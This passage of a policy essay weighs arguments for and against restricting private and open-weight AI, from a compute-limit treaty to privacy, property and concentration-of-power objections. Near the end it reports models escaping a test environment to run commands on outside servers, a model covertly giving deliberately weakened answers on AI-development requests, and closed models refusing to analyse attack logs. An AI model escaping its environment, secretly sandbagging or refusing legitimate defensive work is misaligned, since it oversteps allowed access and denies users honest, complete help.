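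| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

Someone with sixteen unregistered chips could therefore reach the lower limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the higher one.

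The treaty would do little to current private use. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they would prohibit only retraining those models with more than 10^23 FLOP. A person who runs an open-weight model at home could continue to do so, but would have to wait a long time for a much better one. That delay is mostly a side effect, since the limits on training would hold back hosted models just as much.

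Article VIII of the draft restricts research into training AI outside monitored facilities, more efficient training methods and better AI chips. An official body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to prohibit, and governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind. The table shows why decentralised training is included. If a hundred people with sixteen chips each could pool them without losing efficiency, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, and no single site would look suspicious. Pooling chips like this would already break the treaty, and the research ban is meant to ensure that nobody learns how to do it well. Suppression is plainly a means here, because the plan depends on decentralised training remaining difficult.

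### Why limiting chips is not enough

Restricting research is the most unusual part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They explain that a limit on computing gets weaker as methods improve. Historically, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22, and the two-year run on sixteen chips would take about a week.

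The authorities could respond by lowering the limit on chips, but to keep pace they would have to cut it to a third every year. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and one after two and a half. In time, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They would rather restrict the work of thousands of researchers than inspect millions of homes.

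This is a good argument against relying on chip limits for decades. But the model that someone with sixteen chips could train in a week after 4.2 years would be of a kind that already exists, not a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much computing, by present methods, to be safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today. At the same rate of progress, sixteen chips could train it in a two-year run after about 6.3 years, and in a one-week run after about 10.5.

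The threefold rate is an average from years in which companies had ever more computing to experiment with, and it might not continue. If a treaty stopped large experiments, progress might slow even without a ban on research. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at once. A commenter on *It Is Untenable*, an essay about the neglect of open models in forecasts of AI, gives a smaller example. Researchers spent about $4,500 retraining a tiny open model, and it became competitive with the best models at high-school mathematics, though it remained hopeless at everything else. Retraining on that scale would be far too small for the treaty's limits to catch.

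Scher and colleagues also object on moral grounds to monitoring home computers, but their treaty would allow it. The objection appears only in their discussion, and the treaty's articles put no lower bound on the chip limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit for thirty days, and the United States and China could then make the change permanent. If some research continued despite the ban, officials would have to choose between monitoring smaller and smaller computers and letting the treaty fail. They would be under great pressure to choose monitoring, because they would have told the world that failure might mean extinction.

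Governments could also come to restrict private use. The treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models was not dangerous enough to need control. They say that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control use as well, by more invasive means. The longer the world waits to agree to a treaty, the more likely it is that such a model will already be on people's own computers when the treaty begins. An early halt might therefore be better for private AI than a late one.

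### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the powers their treaty would create, which would include tracking important chips and researchers and monitoring training. They reply that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. They argue that the treaty would prevent this and give the world time to set up better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, openness and shared international control would reduce the danger of abuse.

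The comparison is fair only for people who expect a private company to build a superintelligence within a few years. They should not regard the absence of a treaty as risk-free. But if superintelligence is fifty years away, or if several rivals would develop it at about the same time, the treaty's powers would take effect immediately while the dictatorship they were meant to prevent remained speculative.

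The reply also compares the treaty with doing nothing, but the proportionality test would require a government to compare it with milder policies too. Scher and colleagues discuss several, including a shorter pause and better defences, and reject them as too risky. This is a serious defence of the halt itself, but a less convincing defence of each power used to enforce it, such as monitoring where former AI researchers work.

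The precedents are weaker still. The American government's existing mass surveillance shows that it can watch people on a large scale, and many would take that as a warning. Under shared international control, only the United States and China would have a veto. Each could stop the other from using the treaty's powers to gain an advantage abroad, but neither would have much reason to object if the other used them at home against researchers it disliked for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China is a one-party state, so this is a real possibility. The treaty would also have no end date, and a country that left would have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips.

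The strongest point in the treaty's favour is that its powers would directly affect few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. A state that inspects large data centres and interviews some specialists intrudes far less than one that reads everybody's conversations. Their reply is therefore reasonably strong as long as the limit stays near sixteen chips, but it would be much weaker if the limit fell far enough to cover computers people keep at home.

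### Dissent within the safety camp

Many people who fear superintelligence do not want to ban open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who shares that fear, says he is neutral. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but would rather wait for that to become clear than campaign for a ban.

Part of his reasoning is that AI progress has needed enormous amounts of computing. People who download a model can use it, but they can't turn it into a more powerful one. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work openly, Alexander and others objected because they imagined AI as a clever algorithm that anyone could copy and improve. Because progress has instead depended on computing, a government could halt progress at the frontier by stopping the largest training runs. Open models would stop advancing soon afterwards, because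 nobody would be training better ones to publish. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on the same fact and does not restrict published weights.

Alexander also thinks the two dangers call for different timing. A superintelligence that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare before they see any sign of trouble. Criminals give plenty of warning, and he expects that after open models cause damaging computer break-ins, governments will panic and ban the models without any help from safety campaigners. He finds biological attacks more frightening, but notes that the median known attack by a non-state group killed no one. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks a couple of deaths would be enough to bring on a ban. Campaigning for a ban now would use up goodwill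 that the campaign against superintelligence needs.

His own strongest objection is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack in the short time before a large one becomes possible. Another objection is that publication cannot be undone. A ban passed after the first deaths could stop the next model but would not recall the ones already on people's computers, so waiting is safe only if the model that causes the warning could not also cause the catastrophe.

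Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, is relaxed about open weights for a different reason. In the discussion below *It Is Untenable*, he said that an open model a year behind the frontier would hardly matter once progress became very fast, because governments and companies would have far more powerful systems that could find and stop a terrorist group. Until then, he thinks, few groups want to make a supervirus. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to make one and lacked only the knowledge that a language model could provide.

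*AI Researchers and Executives* objects that this defence assumes that users of open models worldwide will be monitored within about two years, which no country could arrange alone and few AI leaders will publicly support. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's view. A policy that leaves open models alone because superintelligent police will watch their users does not really protect private AI. The essay does not call for a ban either. It describes open models as a public good, opposes regulating them today, and asks people to look for alternatives while there is still time.

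### Who opposes private use for its own sake?

It is hard to find anyone who openly defends discouraging private AI as an aim in itself. Astral Codex Ten describes the same difficulty with the campaign against open weights. More than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, but nobody would admit to leading the opposition. Some safety organisations had proposed policies under which open weights could not survive, but they presented the loss as a side effect.

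MacCarthy comes fairly close to defending suppression, since he is willing to make certain models scarce on purpose. He wants the government to outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and to make websites and cloud companies stop supplying them. He compares this to gun control and accepts that some people would still get hold of the models. He thinks it would be enough to drive them underground, where ordinary users would find them about as appealing as stolen credit cards. But he calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and would target only those that have proved dangerous.

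Others object to open weights without objecting to privacy. *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues for halting AI hardware, partly because that would deal with an open-source problem that "defeats all other safety approaches". It treats having fewer open models as a step towards preventing a catastrophe. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. His objection is economic, and it conflicts with the goal of people who want AI to slow down.

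The broadest case for suppression that these arguments support rests on uncertainty about what models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they say that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Tests after training might also miss something, and a model can't be recalled once it is published. Someone who took this seriously might want all unmonitored AI to be scarce, including models that seem harmless, to leave a margin for error. Even then, scarcity would be a means of preventing disaster, and the reason for it would weaken as tests improved. The argument is also much weaker for a small model that millions of people have used for years without incident than for a new one at the frontier.

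## The case from private thought and personal freedom

Keeping even harmless models scarce, to leave a margin for error, would restrict people who will never hurt anyone. Defenders of private AI say these people would lose a basic liberty, the freedom to work things out with nobody watching. Some of their arguments concern thought, while others concern speech, property or the nature of computers, and they don't all support protecting the same things.

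### A diary that answers

Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may now type into a chatbot the doubts they might once have written in a diary, and argue with its replies. Radsch (2026) writes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that chatbots encourage confessions that people would otherwise make only in a diary. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's article adapted from a talk to the Ethereum Foundation, calls prompts "conversations with ourselves" because people write them without worrying how a listener will react. If that is right, anyone who reads a chat log is reading a record of someone's thinking.

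Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to freedom of thought. According to Radsch, this includes the right to form opinions without interference, to keep them private and not to be penalised for them. Governments may limit freedom of expression for reasons such as public safety, but human rights lawyers usually treat the freedom to hold a thought as absolute. If a private chat counted as thought, the proportionality test would not apply, and a government could not justify watching the chat however large the benefits.

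Unlike a diary, a model can supply knowledge its owner lacks, such as that of a chemist or a locksmith. Someone who asks a chemist how to make nerve gas is doing more than thinking, and the chemist may refuse to answer and call the police. Defenders of private thought can reply that people have always used other people's knowledge to think. A state that recorded every page its citizens read would intrude on their thoughts, even though someone else wrote the pages.

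This reply works for most of what people ask a model. It is less convincing when the model gives detailed practical help, such as diagnosing a user's failed experiment, which a library book cannot do. A right to think privately therefore gives people a strong claim to use a model that provides roughly what a good library and a patient tutor would, but a much weaker claim to private use of one that gives expert help in making viruses.

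The right also does not cover everything a model can do. Loeb & Loeb appeal to an old legal distinction: "Thinking is not evidence. Doing is." Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. If an agent on someone's laptop scans a stranger's network for weaknesses, the owner is doing something to the stranger, even though the instructions began as a private conversation.

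The comparison also has a legal difficulty, which Loeb & Loeb acknowledge. The American right against self-incrimination does not generally protect the contents of documents people wrote voluntarily, and the European Court of Human Rights recognises a similar exception. Police with a warrant can read a diary, but no government makes diarists file a copy with the police as they write. Someone can accept that police may search a suspect's computer and still object to the logging rule, which would require a record of everyone's conversations in case any of those people later became a suspect.

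Privacy does not guarantee independent thought, either. Radsch worries about manipulation as much as surveillance, and gives the example of DeepSeek's model, which slants its answers towards Chinese Communist Party policy. Downloading a slanted model does not remove the slant, but its maker can't secretly change a local copy later, and other people can examine the model and try to retrain it.

### Where the logs end up

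People's fear that somebody else will read their chats is realistic. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least twelve American cases in two years in which chatbot histories served as evidence. That is very few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but the cases show that private chats can reach a courtroom in many ways.

Loeb & Loeb describe three of them:

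- In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used Claude to prepare for conversations with his lawyer. The judge ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers covered the exchanges.
- In the *New York Times* copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Those users had nothing to do with the dispute and might never have heard of it.
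- The US Department of Homeland Security was looking for an unidentified man who had told an undercover agent that he used a chatbot. It obtained a warrant that made the provider search for prompts on certain topics connected with child abuse and identify the person who had written them.

Lee (2026) reported in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that an American judge had refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed. The victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had argued for keeping the conversations sealed, partly because the police were still investigating.

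Few people would want the courts to ignore evidence about child abuse or a school shooting. The copyright order is more troubling, because it covered people nobody suspected of anything. The Homeland Security warrant raises a different problem, because investigators started with a topic and worked back to a person. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked about an abortion or a banned political party.

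Police who seize a computer can read whatever local chats its owner has saved. But they have to suspect someone first, and they have no store of other people's conversations to search. A local agent is less private than a local chat because, as Loeb & Loeb point out, it often relies on outside companies for searches and payments, and those companies keep their own records.

### What people avoid when they feel watched

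People may change what they write in their chats if they know somebody could read them, even if nobody ever does. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it deters people from doing something lawful. Courts have often been sceptical of claims about chilling effects, because it is hard to count what people did not say or read.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news put people off reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

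Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after June 2013 than before, by Penney's calculation. A simple average can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (months since the start) + *β*₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + *β*₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here *β*₁ is the earlier trend, *β*₂ is any sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and *β*₃ is any change in the trend after that. Penney left out the article on Hamas, because wars in Gaza had caused huge spikes in its readership, and compared the rest with articles that should not have made readers nervous.

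| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | Down 24% | Growth turned into decline |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive of these | Down 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security, mainly government agencies | Down 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | Down 2% | No clear change |
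| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Growth continued |

The correction accounts for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. After applying it to the 30 sensitive articles, Penney still found a 25% fall in page views.

The size of the chilling effect depends heavily on the comparison. If readership of the sensitive articles would otherwise have followed that of the infrastructure articles, fear of surveillance explains about 24 percentage points of the 26% drop. If it would have followed the uncorrected figures for the security articles, fear explains about seven. The reversal of the trend is harder to attribute to other causes, because none of the comparison groups shows a similar reversal.

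The study also had no true control group, because news of the disclosures reached everyone at once. Penney could not tell whether people had stopped reading about terrorism or were reading about it elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have increased interest in bombs shortly before the disclosures, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The results are good evidence that some people avoided lawful reading, but not a reliable estimate of how many did.

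Experiments can address some of these problems. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. They prompted participants 19 times, each time randomly choosing whether to show them an account of how governments or companies collect people's data. Participants felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when they had seen an account. But those who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, so the effect may be temporary. The experiment also measured how people said they felt, not what they did.

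In a more repressive setting, Karpa (2025) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and found that a reminder of government surveillance made them about three percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. This average effect is small, but it may be larger among people who have the most to fear. An assurance of privacy made no difference, which suggests that such promises may do little for people who know the authorities could still monitor them.

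Evidence about chatbots is thinner and mixed. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which people who ran local models reported sharing most kinds of personal data with AI more often than other users did. This is consistent with privacy making people more open, but people who install local models may also use AI more or have more sensitive things to ask.

Many users of hosted models confide in them anyway. In a survey by DuckDuckGo (2026), which sells privacy products, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that interviewees who used chatbots to help with mental health disorders hardly discussed privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found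 a wide gap between how much they worried about privacy and how they behaved.

One explanation is that being watched bothers people less than philosophers think. Another is that most users forget about the logs. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* argues that people feel safe with chatbots because of an illusion of privacy, and would speak less honestly if they lost it. A law requiring a record of every conversation would plausibly be harder to forget than a company's privacy policy, though nobody has shown this. The evidence therefore supports counting self-censorship as a real drawback of the logging rule, but not the claim that people are already afraid to think.

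### Whether a device can be part of a mind

Some philosophers would say that comparing a chatbot to a diary understates how closely people can be connected to their tools. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, carries it everywhere and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that if the notebook functions as his memory, it is part of his mind.

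Carter and Palermos apply this idea to phones and laptops in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016). They reason that harming the parts of a person responsible for their mental faculties is assault, and that those parts can include a device. Deliberately wrecking such a device would then be closer to assault than to property damage. They do not try to prove that minds extend into devices, and conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

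They set a fairly strict condition for a device to count, which is that the person and the device must continuously affect each other in what engineers call a feedback loop. A phone number stored on a SIM card fails because the information travels only one way. Pen and paper pass when someone uses them for a long calculation, since each written line changes the next thought, which in turn changes the next line. A long exchange with a language model seems to pass easily.

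This would make reading someone's chats much like reading their mind, and confiscating a model worse than confiscating a television. Carter and Palermos imagine two people whose laptops are ruined by the same malicious program. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging it to suit the way they work. Only the second person has lost part of their mind. Similarly, a government that took away a model someone had spent years adapting would seriously injure that person. But if it prevented a developer from publishing next year's model, it would not remove anything from anyone's mind, because nobody would depend on that model yet.

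Carter and Palermos consider the objection that a device can't be part of a person because its owner can buy another. They reply that the same objection would apply to a bionic arm. Even if artificial arms became as good as natural ones, destroying one would count only as property damage, which seems wrong.

A harder problem is that their condition appears too broad. Two scientists who argue all afternoon also affect each other continuously, but it would be strange to conclude that each is part of the other's mind, or that a spy who overheard them had read a single mind. A model that supplies expertise its user lacks resembles the other scientist at least as much as it resembles Otto's notebook. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, raises a similar concern about a later book by Palermos, warning that extending mental privacy to devices may produce an "undue assimilation" of things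 that ought to remain distinct.

The law can protect devices without settling what a mind is. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police needed a warrant to search an arrested man's phone, even though they could search his wallet without one. The ruling rested on how much a phone reveals about its owner, and did not depend on Chief Justice John Roberts's remark that a visitor from Mars might take phones for part of human anatomy. A chat history also reveals a great deal about its owner, whether it is stored on a laptop or in a data centre, so the same reasoning supports limits on searches of both local and hosted chats. It does not show that people are entitled to have a model at home.

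### Speech and property

Some campaigners appeal to the freedom to speak and to use one's own property. Right to Compute, a group whose slogan legislators in Montana and New Hampshire have put into bills, argues that "Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech." The group says it would be absurd to protect free speech only for the unaided voice and let the government forbid printing and telephones.

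The Soviet Union tightly controlled copying machines because people used them to spread forbidden writing. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool's design can also take away the freedom the tool gives. Some copiers, for example, mark each page so that investigators can trace it to the machine. Stanley hopes that good models will run on people's own computers, where AI companies could not censor them or spy on their users. A novelist who wants help with a brutal murder scene should not have to persuade a company that the scene is fiction.

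The property argument is simpler. Someone who runs a model on their own computer, using weights they obtained lawfully, is using their property to do arithmetic, so other people need a good reason to interfere.

Restrictions on what people do with their own property are sometimes justified. The owner of a printing press may not forge banknotes, and the owner of a cellar may not fill it with explosives. If a particular model really were as dangerous to the neighbours as those explosives, owning the computer it ran on would be no defence. As for speech, a novelist whose AI provider refused to help with a scene could still write it unaided or look for a more tolerant provider, even without a local model.

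Right to Compute replies that such restrictions are paternalistic and that citizens equipped with AI can look after themselves. The charge of paternalism is mistaken, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and supporters of suppression mostly want to protect other people. Mill hated paternalism but would have taken that reason seriously. Citizens equipped with AI might well become better at spotting fraud, but they could not necessarily protect themselves from an epidemic.

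The argument still supports a presumption in the owner's favour. The state has to show that a use is dangerous before it interferes, and the owner does not have to show that the use is valuable. This presumption rules out a law that forbids every unrecorded conversation, because most of those conversations endanger nobody, but it does not rule out a law against a specific model that has failed a fair test.

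### Computers that run everything except one program

Even a narrow ban could threaten every computer owner, depending on how the government enforced it. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Doctorow (2011) explained why in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk about general-purpose computers that he gave long before most people had heard of language models.

Doctorow pointed out that lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car, but they cannot order manufacturers to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Computers are more like wheels than cars, even though each program seems to be a separate feature that someone could remove. A computer that can run ordinary programs can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs all of them except those the government wants to ban.

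The nearest substitute is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches what the owner runs and stops anything on a forbidden list. Owners would switch this software off if they could, so it has to hide from them and resist their commands. Doctorow calls this a "fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". Sony had already shipped six million music CDs that secretly installed similar software to stop people copying them. Remote control is also open to abuse. A school district near Philadelphia gave its students laptops with hidden monitoring software that photographed them thousands of times, sometimes when they were asleep or undressed.

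Language models fit the argument well because the program that runs one mostly multiplies numbers, as many games and image editors do. To block a forbidden model, the hidden software would have to inspect the owner's files and recognise the model even after someone had compressed or retrained it. Buyers already accept locked games consoles, but they can also buy an unlocked computer, and a law requiring the lock would remove that choice.

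However, a government can outlaw something without building the prohibition into every computer. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and police mainly enforce the law by investigating suspects. A government could forbid the possession of a dangerous model in the same way and leave everyone else's computer alone. Doctorow's argument does not rule this out, and he admits that there will be programs that frighten him.

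Doctorow answers that governments do not stop there. The laws that followed a 1996 copyright treaty made it illegal to break the locks on digital music and films or to tell others how, and made it easy to have material removed from the internet without going to court. Copying still got easier, and by 2011 the US Congress was considering a bill that would also have banned tools for getting round blocks on websites. Supporters of a failed measure can always say that it did not go far enough and ask for a stricter one. Bans on models might fail in the same way, depending on how well they can be enforced. The risk of escalation is greatest when a government promises that nobody will run a certain model, because the promise is broken if even one person runs it on a laptop.

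The argument is weaker against controls on the largest computers, because a government can count specialised chips in data centres without looking inside anyone's laptop. Doctorow's worry would apply again if ordinary computers became powerful enough to matter for AI safety, as Scher and colleagues fear they eventually will.

### Running, publishing and training

Nearly all these arguments are strongest when a person runs a model for their own use. The conversation may be as intimate as a diary, the computer belongs to the user, and nobody else suffers unless the user goes on to do something harmful. Doing harm takes a separate decision, which is why Huemer thinks the law should not usually forbid running the model. The case is weaker when somebody runs a thousand agents at once or sells access to strangers, because that is a business, and its owner can't reasonably call its activities private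 thought.

Publishing a model differs from using one privately because it affects other people. A developer can't defend publication on grounds of privacy, since its purpose is to give others the weights. Freedom of expression may protect the developer, but published weights can't be recalled if releasing them was a mistake, and the people harmed may never have used AI. It is therefore fair to ask developers for evidence of safety before publication, even though it would be outrageous to ask users for a reason before each conversation.

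A defender of private thought can correctly object that a right to run models is useless if nobody may publish any. This rules out a general ban on publishing weights, but it requires only that some good models remain available, not every model that anyone has trained. Freedom to read likewise does not require a weapons laboratory to publish all its documents.

It is less clear how good those models have to be. Right to Compute warns that people without access to computing will fall behind those who have it. If hosted models became far better than anything people could run at home, someone who wanted advice about a frightening diagnosis might have to choose between good advice and private advice. A government that deliberately kept private models weak would make that choice harder and would owe people an explanation, even if it let them keep the models they had. The explanation would be easier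 to accept if private models were worse only at dangerous skills, such as growing viruses, and not at medicine or law as a whole.

The arguments for being free to run a model privately also cover some kinds of training. They apply almost as strongly to someone who fine-tunes a small model on their own letters so that it writes like them, because that person is adapting a tool for private use. Training a frontier model takes a data centre and is much more like building a factory. The owners have property rights, but nobody needs to build such a model in order to think, and inspectors can check how much computing it uses without reading anyone's private writing.

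Decentralised training is a hard case for this argument because it can use people's home computers for a project that has little to do with their private lives. A volunteer who had to stop contributing would lose little freedom of thought. But to make sure every volunteer had stopped, the government might have to monitor activity on home computers, which would intrude on the people who were only writing to themselves.

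## The case from concentrated power

If decentralised AI became scarce, nearly everyone would have to use AI through a few companies, under rules that those companies and their governments made. Some opponents of suppression would object to this even if nobody read users' conversations, because of the power it would give the people in charge. Many of these opponents expect that power to do more harm than criminals running AI on their own computers would.

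### Depending on permission

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the best-known modern account of what is wrong with living at someone else's mercy. Pettit considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes. He thinks this slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave must stay in the master's good graces. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's choices. Under this definition, being left alone is not enough for freedom, and someone who needs permission is unfree even if they always get it.

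People who rely on hosted models depend on their providers in a similar but far milder way. Suppose a translator has used a hosted model every day for three years without having a request refused. The provider can still close the account, retire the model or change how it answers, and the translator has no say. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had done nothing wrong, but they depended on a company that itself depended on a government. Astral Codex Ten suggests that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks warns of "digital feudalism" if companies keep the best models behind paywalls.

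Pettit objects only to power that nobody can check. People can depend on electricity companies without being serfs, because in many countries the law stops a company from cutting off a customer it dislikes. A similar law could make AI providers give notice, reasons and a right of appeal before closing an account. Competition would also help, because customers could leave. Decentralised AI is therefore only one remedy for domination, but it has an advantage over the others because a local model keeps working even when the government is the one that wants to cut the user off.

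Pettit's theory can also justify restrictions. A gang that could shut down a hospital's computers at will would dominate the patients, and Pettit expects the state to protect people from private power as well as to keep its own power under citizens' control. An official who can forbid any model at discretion threatens freedom in this sense much more than a published safety test with a right of appeal to a court. The logging rule does badly by this standard because it would give officials power over everyone who had asked an embarrassing question.

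### How safety rules could concentrate control

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules meant to make models safe would put them in the wrong hands. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

He starts by claiming that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help anyone do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have the whole model and can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

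If AI became the most powerful technology, people would not accept being denied unrestricted access to it. Howard expects rich companies and governments to train their own models, and criminals to get hold of existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the AI companies or at the agency that licensed them, which might become the most powerful body in the world. The wealthy and the unscrupulous would then have unrestricted AI, while everyone else would have only the filtered version.

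Howard accepts that if AI progress stalled, licensing would do only modest damage by favouring some established companies. He objects to licensing in the case it was designed for, where AI becomes enormously powerful.

Howard's claim that nobody can stop weights from leaking weakens his warning about power concentrating in a small elite. If copies soon reached everybody who looked for them, the elite would not stay small. The argument is strongest if leaked models reach people with money or criminal contacts but not schoolteachers and small businesses.

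Two of Howard's assumptions are also out of date. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them. But according to Truth on the Market, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that test. Howard's belief that there was plenty of time also now looks complacent. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%.

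Howard reports that in 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor listed five risks of letting only a handful of companies build the best models. If everyone relied on the same few models, one security flaw could expose them all, and the same mistakes would turn up everywhere. The companies would also set the limits of acceptable speech and could sway people's opinions. The fifth risk was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise.

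In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means trying to limit how many people have capable models, while resilience means assuming that many people will have them and preparing society to limit the damage. They doubt that nonproliferation can last as training gets cheaper, and they think relying on it makes society brittle, because people who expect dangerous models to stay restricted do not prepare for their spread. They would put most defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for advertising or phishing, but email software can check the sender and the links.

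The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence for this view. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the logs of the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines instead. This is only one case, but it shows that the safeguards of closed models can hinder the victim of an attack.

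Resilience is less reassuring against disease, because human bodies can't be patched like software and resilience takes time to build. If reliable checks on orders for dangerous biological materials took five years to set up, and a model that made those checks essential was one year away, temporarily limiting the model could protect people in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against restricting models permanently than against delaying them.

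### A model that would not help build its rivals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it gave its critics a concrete example of the power they feared. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a hidden safeguard in the model's 319-page documentation. If Fable 5 detected a request connected with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. When it detected dangerous requests about biology or hacking, it openly passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

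Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the case of people who thought AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Howard pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that others feared it would harm academic research.

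Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), citing Maxwell Zeff at WIRED, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard to release the model quickly, because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses and it therefore takes longer to make robust. It said a hidden safeguard can also be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Under the new policy, Fable 5 would openly pass flagged requests to the weaker model Opus 4.8, and developers who used Fable 5 through their own software would get a reason for the refusal.

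The reversal was only partial, because the restriction stayed in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, says the company is concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It adds that Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The filter is meant to be narrow and to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

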